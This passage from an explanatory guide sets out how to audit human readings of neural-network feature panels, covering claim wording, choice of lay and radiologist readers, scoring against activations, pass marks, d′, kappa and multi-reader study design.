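| Overlooking something in plain view | Domain experts, for things they have learned to ignore | Strong that it occurs; one small experiment in which experts did worse; untested on panels | One panel with a planted artifact per reader, then a direct question |
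| Stopping after the first explanation | All; lay readers may miss more second causes of a different kind | Strong for search in single images; cause disputed; untested on panels | Required second hypothesis, on panels with and without a second cause |
| Missing what is rare | All; domain experts may bring expectations from clinical work | Strong for search, including real clinical work; untested on panels | Planted artifacts at different rates for different readers |
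| Carry-over from the previous image | All, about equally | Moderate; small samples and artificial tasks; untested on panels | Separately shuffled order; same test image after different images |
| Looking for agreement | Unknown; domain experts can explain away more exceptions | Strong for number rules; no comparison of groups on panels | Unlabeled exemplars for a second reader; a description of what would prove the rule wrong |
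| Seeing a pattern in unrelated images | Unknown | Moderate; measured on sets of sentences with few readers | Known share of random and mixed panels, with "nothing in common" allowed |
| Naming a disease instead of an artifact | Domain experts, for harmless and familiar artifacts | Weak; inferred from other tasks | Planted artifact with near misses, in versions where each cause is the true one |
| Blaming an artifact instead of a disease | Machine-learning experts | Weak; inferred from one survey | The version in which the disease is the true cause |

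## Running an audit: questions, readers, scores and pass marks

No published standard appears to exist for auditing how people read feature panels. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) report in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers, has no standardized system for auditing experiments. They call for one but do not set out specific rules. They also note that the EU AI Act requires enough transparency for the people deploying a system to interpret its output, but does not make clear how much is enough.

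*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends that researchers define the scope of a study, set baselines, apply their method, evaluate it on five dimensions and report all five. One of the five is human interpretability, but the protocol does not specify who the humans should be. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) offers a framework for assessing and reporting explanations such as heat maps and confidence scores, rather than panels of top-activating examples.

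An auditor therefore has to assemble a procedure from the experiments on panels and from radiology's experience of testing readers. One reasonable order is:

1. State the claim about the feature and what would count against it.
2. Choose readers who suit the claim.
3. Train them and check that they understand the task.
4. Show the panel and ask for a name.
5. Ask for predictions on inputs the readers have not seen.
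6. Score the predictions against the network's real activations.
7. Apply a pass mark chosen in advance.
8. Report the results, including the failures.

This is a proposal based on the evidence for the separate steps. Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence.

### Stating the claim

"This feature responds to fluid" is too vague to test. A better version would be "On X-rays from this hospital, the feature's activation is above 2 when there is fluid around the lung, whether or not there is a drainage tube." This specifies the images and the activation level that counts as active. To test it, the auditor also needs to include near misses, such as fluid without a tube.

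An auditor needs many test images to support a claim about one feature, and many features to support a claim about a whole network. In a pilot for their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues collected judgments on 80 neurons, then simulated smaller studies using parts of the data. With 30 neurons, the average score typically differed from the full result by 0.014. With 60 it differed by only 0.006, but this overstates the precision because the 60 came from the same 80 that supplied the full result. With all 80 neurons but only three trials on one image for each, it differed by 0.028. Colin and colleagues therefore tested as many features as they could.

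The auditor should also choose the score in advance. Lan and colleagues show why with an imaginary study of a model that flags signs of a heart attack in patient descriptions. Auditors reproduce the study's main results on new data and find its baselines sound. But the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors compare "urgent" with "not urgent" instead, several parts of the network that had looked important have little effect or the opposite effect, and the study's central claim fails.

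### Choosing and training readers

If the claim is about what radiologists can see in chest X-rays, the readers should be chest radiologists. The auditor should record their knowledge of neural networks separately, since "expert" can mean training in either field. The "domain experts" in *DECODE*, for example, were three interpretability researchers. They earned $70 an hour, compared with about $16 for the online participants in Colin and colleagues' 2026 study, and radiologists would probably cost more than either.

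Both studies trained their readers. The researchers in *DECODE* had a 30-minute tutorial, and Colin and colleagues gave participants six practice trials. Colin and colleagues kept only the participants who passed at least four of these trials, answered all four attention checks correctly and took a normal amount of time, which left 377 of about 440. An audit that compares groups should apply the same rules to each. If it excludes careless lay readers but keeps every radiologist, it will understate the radiologists' advantage.

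Practice panels should come from features the audit does not test, and feedback should stop when practice ends. Otherwise the auditor measures how fast people learn as well as how well they read a panel. The auditor could also give lay readers a short lesson on X-rays, but the results would then apply only to lay people who have had that lesson.

Readers should not be asked to grade the explanations. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), people with three levels of expertise rated explanations of two systems. For one system, beginners rated faithfulness 4.19 on average and experts rated it 3.87. For the other, the gap between beginners and experts was 0.65 points. An audit based on ratings could therefore get a better result just by recruiting beginners. Lan and colleagues list reliance on subjective human scoring as a warning sign in an interpretability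 study. Asking readers to predict activations avoids this problem because their predictions can be checked against the network's actual activations.

### Collecting names before predictions

Readers should name the feature and state their confidence before they see any test images, because the images can give away the answer even without feedback. A reader who sees an X-ray with fluid and no tube beside one with a tube and no fluid will realize that the auditor suspects the tube.

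Readers' descriptions of a feature are harder to score than their predictions. Colin and colleagues measured *plausibility* by using the model CLIP to compare each description with the active parts of the nine exemplars. They measured *agreement* by using another model to compare different people's descriptions of the same feature. If readers are unsure and disagree, the panel is probably ambiguous. If they are confident but their descriptions are implausible, they have probably misread it.

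CLIP is a general-purpose model, so it may score clinical names inaccurately. It also compares a name only with images that activate the feature, so it may not detect that a name is too broad. A better test is to give the name to readers who have not seen the panel and ask them to predict activations. Bouchacourt and Brison had doctors do this with descriptions written by a language model. The doctors' average ratings had an AUC of 0.92, which means that a random active passage would get a higher rating than a random inactive one 92% of the time.

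The new readers must understand the name. If a radiologist writes "blunted costophrenic angle", meaning that fluid has filled the sharp corner at the bottom of the lung, lay people will predict badly even if the name is right.

### Testing the whole range of activations

Recall on the top exemplars cannot reveal that a name is too broad, so *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) recommends measures that can. Suppose 1,000 of 50,000 X-rays show fluid, and a feature is active on exactly those 1,000. The table compares four possible names for the feature.

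| Name | X-rays that fit | Recall | Precision | Forced choice | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A large amount of fluid | 500 | 50% | 100% | 75% | 0.70 |
| Fluid | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| A white area low in the chest | 2,000 | 100% | 50% | 99% | 0.70 |
| Chest X-ray | 50,000 | 100% | 2% | 50% | none |

Precision is the share, among X-rays that fit the name, that activate the feature. The forced-choice column gives the score for a reader who applies the name perfectly, sees one active and one inactive X-ray drawn at random, and guesses if both or neither fit. The correlation measures how closely fit to the name tracks activation across all 50,000 X-rays. "Chest X-ray" fits every image, so its correlation is undefined.

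The forced-choice test penalizes the narrow name heavily but barely penalizes the broad one, "a white area low in the chest", because a random inactive X-ray rarely has such an area. If the auditor always chose an inactive X-ray that did, such as one showing pneumonia, accuracy with the broad name would fall from 99% to 50%. A forced-choice audit needs near misses like this to detect names that are too broad.

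Oikarinen and colleagues ran a similar check on 18 measures. They took the correct labels for a neuron and either removed half of them or added random ones until there were twice as many. A good measure should give a worse score in both cases. Only five did so reliably, including correlation and F1. Recall and AUC both failed when labels were added. The researchers consider Zimmermann and colleagues' forced-choice test to be roughly a measure of AUC. But correlation failed too when half the test inputs came from the top of the ranking and half were random. They recommend forming an explanation on one set of data and testing it on another.

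### Making whole-range tests affordable

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure this correlation with crowd workers. The workers saw a description of a neuron with 15 images at a time and selected the images that fit the description. Labeling 50,000 images for one description would cost about $600, so testing a few thousand neurons could cost about $1 million.

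The workers also made mistakes on about 23% of judgments, which matters most for rare features. If a feature is active on 2% of images and one worker with that error rate labels each image, even a perfect name would have a correlation of only about 0.18, because mistakes on the other 98% of images would far outnumber the correct labels on the 2%. An error rate of 5% would still cut the correlation to about 0.50.

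The researchers reduced the cost in two ways. First, they chose more informative images. SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, estimated how well each image fit the description. A program was then more likely to draw images where both this estimate and the neuron's activation were far from average, since these affect the correlation most. It drew a fifth of the images at random in case SigLIP was wrong. To avoid bias, the researchers gave less weight to images that were more likely to be drawn, so an image with ten times the usual chance counted a tenth as much. This sampling method cut the number of images needed about 13-fold.

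Second, they pooled several workers' answers using Bayes' rule:

P(fits | answers) = P(answers | fits) × P(fits) / P(answers)

Suppose 5% of images fit the description and each worker has a 23% error rate. If all three workers select an image, it has a 66% chance of fitting. If only two do, the chance is 15%. A majority vote would count both images as fitting. Pooling ratings into a probability in this way cut the number of ratings needed per image to about a third.

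Together, the two methods cut costs about 40-fold, so a study of 1,000 pairs of neurons and descriptions, with 180 images per pair and three workers per image, cost $2,160 instead of about $90,000. The descriptions did poorly, with average correlations of about 0.2 at best. The best description method was the only one designed to explain the whole range of activations. Newer methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they focused on top-activating images and produced descriptions that were too specific.

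The researchers warn that crowd workers are not experts, so their ratings might favor simple descriptions over ones that require domain knowledge. They suggest that specialized subjects may need expert raters. Pooling the workers' answers does not solve this problem, because the formula treats their mistakes as independent. If every lay worker mistakes pneumonia for fluid, three matching answers are no more reliable than one.

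Some of the errors probably came from carelessness or ambiguity rather than ignorance. When three of the researchers rated images for the ten neurons in a validation test, their kappa was 0.77, compared with 0.40 for crowd workers. An auditor could use the same sampling method with radiologists, although the savings would be smaller if SigLIP could not recognize fluid on an X-ray.

### Setting the pass mark

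*Glyph* (2026), a study of features learned from clinical data, called a feature interpretable if its description could be used to distinguish active from inactive examples with at least 75% accuracy. Of the features from radiology reports, 88.6% met this threshold. The descriptions also worked for 76.6% and 86.7% of features at two other sites. A similar check would be useful in an audit. The choice of 75% is less convincing, because the researchers based it on earlier work that used an F1 of 0.75, which is a different measure.

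A percentage is also not enough without the number of trials. If a reader has a chance b of answering correctly without understanding the feature, the probability of at least k correct answers out of n is

P = Σ C(n, i) × bⁱ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. If readers are guessing between two images, the chance of getting at least 15 out of 20 right is 21,700 / 1,048,576, or about 2%. That seems strict for one feature. But if an audit tests 40 meaningless features, it should expect 0.8 false passes, or about one, and has a 57% chance of at least one.

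The guessing rate may not be 50%, either. In Colin and colleagues' test with uninformative exemplars, it was 60.0% for one network. At that rate, the chance of guessing at least 15 answers correctly is 12.6%, or about five false passes in 40. The table compares three pass marks.

| Pass mark | Passes by guessing (50%) | Passes with a 60% baseline | Passes with true accuracy of 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
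| 15 of 20 | 2.1% | 12.6% | 80% |
| 17 of 20 | 0.13% | 1.6% | 41% |
| 31 of 40 | 0.03% | 1.6% | 73% |

Raising the mark from 15 to 17 removes most false passes, but it also fails more than half of the features that people can read with 80% accuracy. Doubling the number of trials lets most of these features pass without increasing the false passes. An auditor who can't run that many trials should add a third category, "undecided", for features that score between the two marks.

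The auditor can find the right baseline by showing some readers the same test images with uninformative exemplars. The baseline can change the conclusions as well as the pass mark. Zimmermann and colleagues' participants scored 83% on the network ResNet-50 and 80% on the network ViT-B/32. But those scores are 23 and about 26 points above the baselines Colin and colleagues measured, so ViT-B/32 ranks higher once the baselines are subtracted.

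The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent. Twenty answers from one reader all depend on the same interpretation of the panel, and twenty readers who see the same two test images may all look at them in the same way. Auditors should use several readers and many different pairs of images.

### Measuring sensitivity and agreement

Accuracy is hard to compare when some scores are near 100%. For a forced choice between two images, the sensitivity measure d′ is

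d′ = √2 × z(accuracy)

where z is the same function as in the radiology experiments. The formula assumes that readers do not favor one side of the screen. The 92% that Borowski and colleagues' experts scored with real exemplars gives √2 × 1.41 ≈ 2.0, and their 82% with synthetic images gives about 1.3. Five extra points count for more near the top of the scale. Going from 92% to 97% adds about 0.67 to d′, while going from 60% to 65% adds only about 0.19.

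Kappa makes a similar adjustment for agreement. Suppose two readers each judge 100 panels and call 70 of them coherent. They agree on 80 panels. If their answers were unrelated, they would both say "coherent" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both say "incoherent" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so they would agree on 58% by chance. Then

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

The readers achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. If each had called 90 panels coherent, chance agreement would be 82%, and the same 80 agreements would give a kappa of −0.11. They would never have agreed that a panel was incoherent. The auditor should therefore publish kappa along with how often each reader gave each answer.

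### A worked audit with two groups and two kinds of feature

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether medical training helps people read medical features. The auditor recruits 12 radiologists and 12 lay people, and chooses 20 features from a network trained on everyday photographs and 20 from a chest X-ray network. Each person answers four forced-choice questions per feature, or 160 in total. These are the invented results:

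| | Everyday features | Clinical features | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lay readers | 85% | 60% | 72.5% |
| Radiologists | 86% | 82% | 84% |
| Radiologists' lead | 1 point | 22 points | 11.5 points |

The overall lead of 11.5 points is a poor measure of domain expertise because it depends on the mix of features. With the same accuracies, the lead would have been 5.2 points if 32 of the 40 features had been everyday ones, and 17.8 points if 32 had been clinical.

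The 22-point lead on clinical features is a better measure, but part of it could have other causes. Radiologists might be more careful than the lay readers or more used to difficult tests. Those advantages should also help them with everyday features, where they led by only 1 point. The effect of domain expertise is the difference between the two leads, which statisticians call an *interaction*:

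(82 − 60) − (86 − 85) = 21 points.

Suppose instead that lay readers had scored 70% on everyday features and radiologists 92%, with the same clinical scores as before. The radiologists would have led by 22 points on both kinds of feature, so the interaction would be zero. This would suggest that the radiologists were better at the test in general, and would give no evidence that medical knowledge helped.

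The auditor should also calculate the interaction in d′, because very easy everyday features can hide a general advantage for radiologists and so create a false interaction. In the original example, the radiologists' lead in d′ is about 0.94 on clinical features and 0.06 on everyday ones, so the interaction is about 0.87.

The lay readers scored 60% on clinical features, which is no better than the score Colin and colleagues found with uninformative exemplars. Without a baseline for these X-rays, the auditor can't tell whether the lay readers learned anything from the panels.

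An auditor who also wanted to know whether knowledge of networks helps could add a group of machine-learning experts to the same design.

### Treating readers and features as samples

The auditor wants to draw conclusions about radiologists and clinical features in general, but has tested only 12 people and 20 features. The scores might be higher or lower with another 12 radiologists or another 20 features. Radiologists face a similar problem when they evaluate a new scanner or AI tool, so they use *multi-reader multi-case* studies, in which several readers interpret images from many patients. According to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, the US Food and Drug Administration requires this design for evaluating imaging tests before they go on the market. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* notes that researchers often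 evaluate AI devices with clinicians using them.

According to *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, if the analysis treats both readers and cases as samples, the results apply to similar readers and similar cases. If it treats the readers as fixed, the results apply to new cases but only to those readers. If it treats the cases as fixed, the results apply to new readers but only for those cases. The paper recommends at least four readers, and preferably more, for conclusions about readers in general.

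In a panel audit, features take the place of cases. Suppose readers in the worked example differ in how much better they do on clinical than on everyday features, with a standard deviation of 8 points. Features of the same kind differ in how far the radiologists lead, with a standard deviation of 15 points. With two groups of 12 readers and two sets of 20 features, the standard error of the interaction is roughly

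√(2 × 8²/12 + 2 × 15²/20) = √(10.7 + 22.5) ≈ 5.8 points.

The 95% interval for the interaction runs from about 9 to 33 points, a margin of about 12 points either way. An auditor who ignored the differences between features would get a margin of only about 7 points, which would be right for new readers of these same 40 features but too narrow for untested features.

Adding readers can't make up for having too few features. With four features of each kind, the margin would be about 22 points and the interval would include zero. Increasing each group from 12 to 100 readers would reduce the margin only to about 21 points. The auditor should also choose the test features at random from the set the claim covers, because hand-picked features do not represent the rest.

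Other parts of the radiology design carry over directly. Readers see the cases in random order and don't know how many are abnormal. In a *fully crossed* study, every reader interprets every case, which makes it easier to tell a hard feature from a weak reader. In a *split-plot* study, different groups of readers interpret different sets of cases, which reduces the work for each person. If readers see the same case twice, researchers often wait at least a month between readings so that the readers don't remember it. An auditor comparing a panel with and without near misses could do the same, or show each version to different people.

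### Deciding which readers to use

With the invented accuracies and a pass mark of 15 out of 20, lay readers would pass about 93% of everyday features and radiologists about 95%, so the choice of readers would hardly matter for those features. But lay readers would pass only about 13% of clinical features, compared with 86% for radiologists. If an audit of 40 clinical features used only lay readers, about 35 would be classed as unreadable, even though radiologists could read most of them.

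When both groups read the same panels, the combination of results suggests what to do next.

| Lay readers | Domain experts | Likely explanation | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | Pass | The theme is visible without training | Use lay readers for similar features, after a test with near misses |
| Fail | Pass | The theme requires domain knowledge | Rely on the experts |
| Pass | Fail | The experts overlooked an artifact or chose too narrow a name | Test the lay readers' explanation with near misses |
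| Fail | Fail | The feature has several meanings, the panel is poor or nobody recognized the theme | Try a new panel and add machine-learning experts |

Lay readers are enough if a pilot with near misses has shown that they are as accurate as experts on the same kind of feature, within a margin the auditor set in advance. The audit should also limit its claim to whether people can predict the activation. A high lay score is good evidence that they can, even if the readers don't know the medical term for what they see.

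An audit needs domain experts if the feature's name is clinical, or if the test images differ in ways that only an expert can see, as with fluid and pneumonia. It also needs them to choose the near misses and to judge whether a hospital can accept a model that relies on the feature. Adding more lay readers would not solve these problems, because they would all lack the same knowledge.

Testing both lay readers and radiologists is useful if the feature might respond to an artifact, because each group may notice things the other misses. An audit needs both groups if its claim is about expertise itself. An auditor can also save money by having lay readers test every feature first, then having radiologists test all the features that failed and a random sample of those that passed. The random sample is needed because a feature can pass when lay readers match appearances, even if they give it the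 wrong name.

Suppose a medical network has 160 features that need no medical knowledge, such as letters and borders, and 40 that do. With the accuracies above, about 46 features would fail the lay test. Radiologists would read those and perhaps 30 of the features that passed, or 76 instead of all 200. The reduction would be much smaller if most of the features needed medical knowledge.

### Reporting the audit

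Even in radiology, many reader studies leave out basic information. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* reviewed 51 of them and found that 11 did not describe the readers' experience and six did not make clear whether the readers had been trained for the task. In 34 studies, researchers applied extra criteria when selecting cases, such as choosing difficult ones, but only 18 of those studies stated explicitly how. The studies were also small, with a median of six readers.

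A report on a panel audit should include at least the following:

- the claim, the activation that counted as active, and the result that would have refuted the claim
- the number of readers in each group, their training in the subject and in machine learning, their pay, and how many the auditor excluded and why
- the instructions, practice trials and feedback
- how the auditor chose the features, and how many candidates they left out
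- the dataset behind each panel, the exemplars' ranks, the number of patients, and any contrast images, marks or metadata
- how the auditor chose the test images, including near misses, and whether any came from the same patients as the exemplars
- every name that readers gave, with their confidence, before they made predictions
- results on incoherent panels, planted artifacts and uninformative exemplars
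- accuracy and d′ for each group on each kind of feature, with intervals that treat readers and features as samples
- kappa, with the number of times each reader gave each answer
- the pass mark, when the auditor set it, and the number of false passes to expect
- every feature that failed or remained undecided
- any test of whether the network uses the feature, such as suppressing it and checking the output
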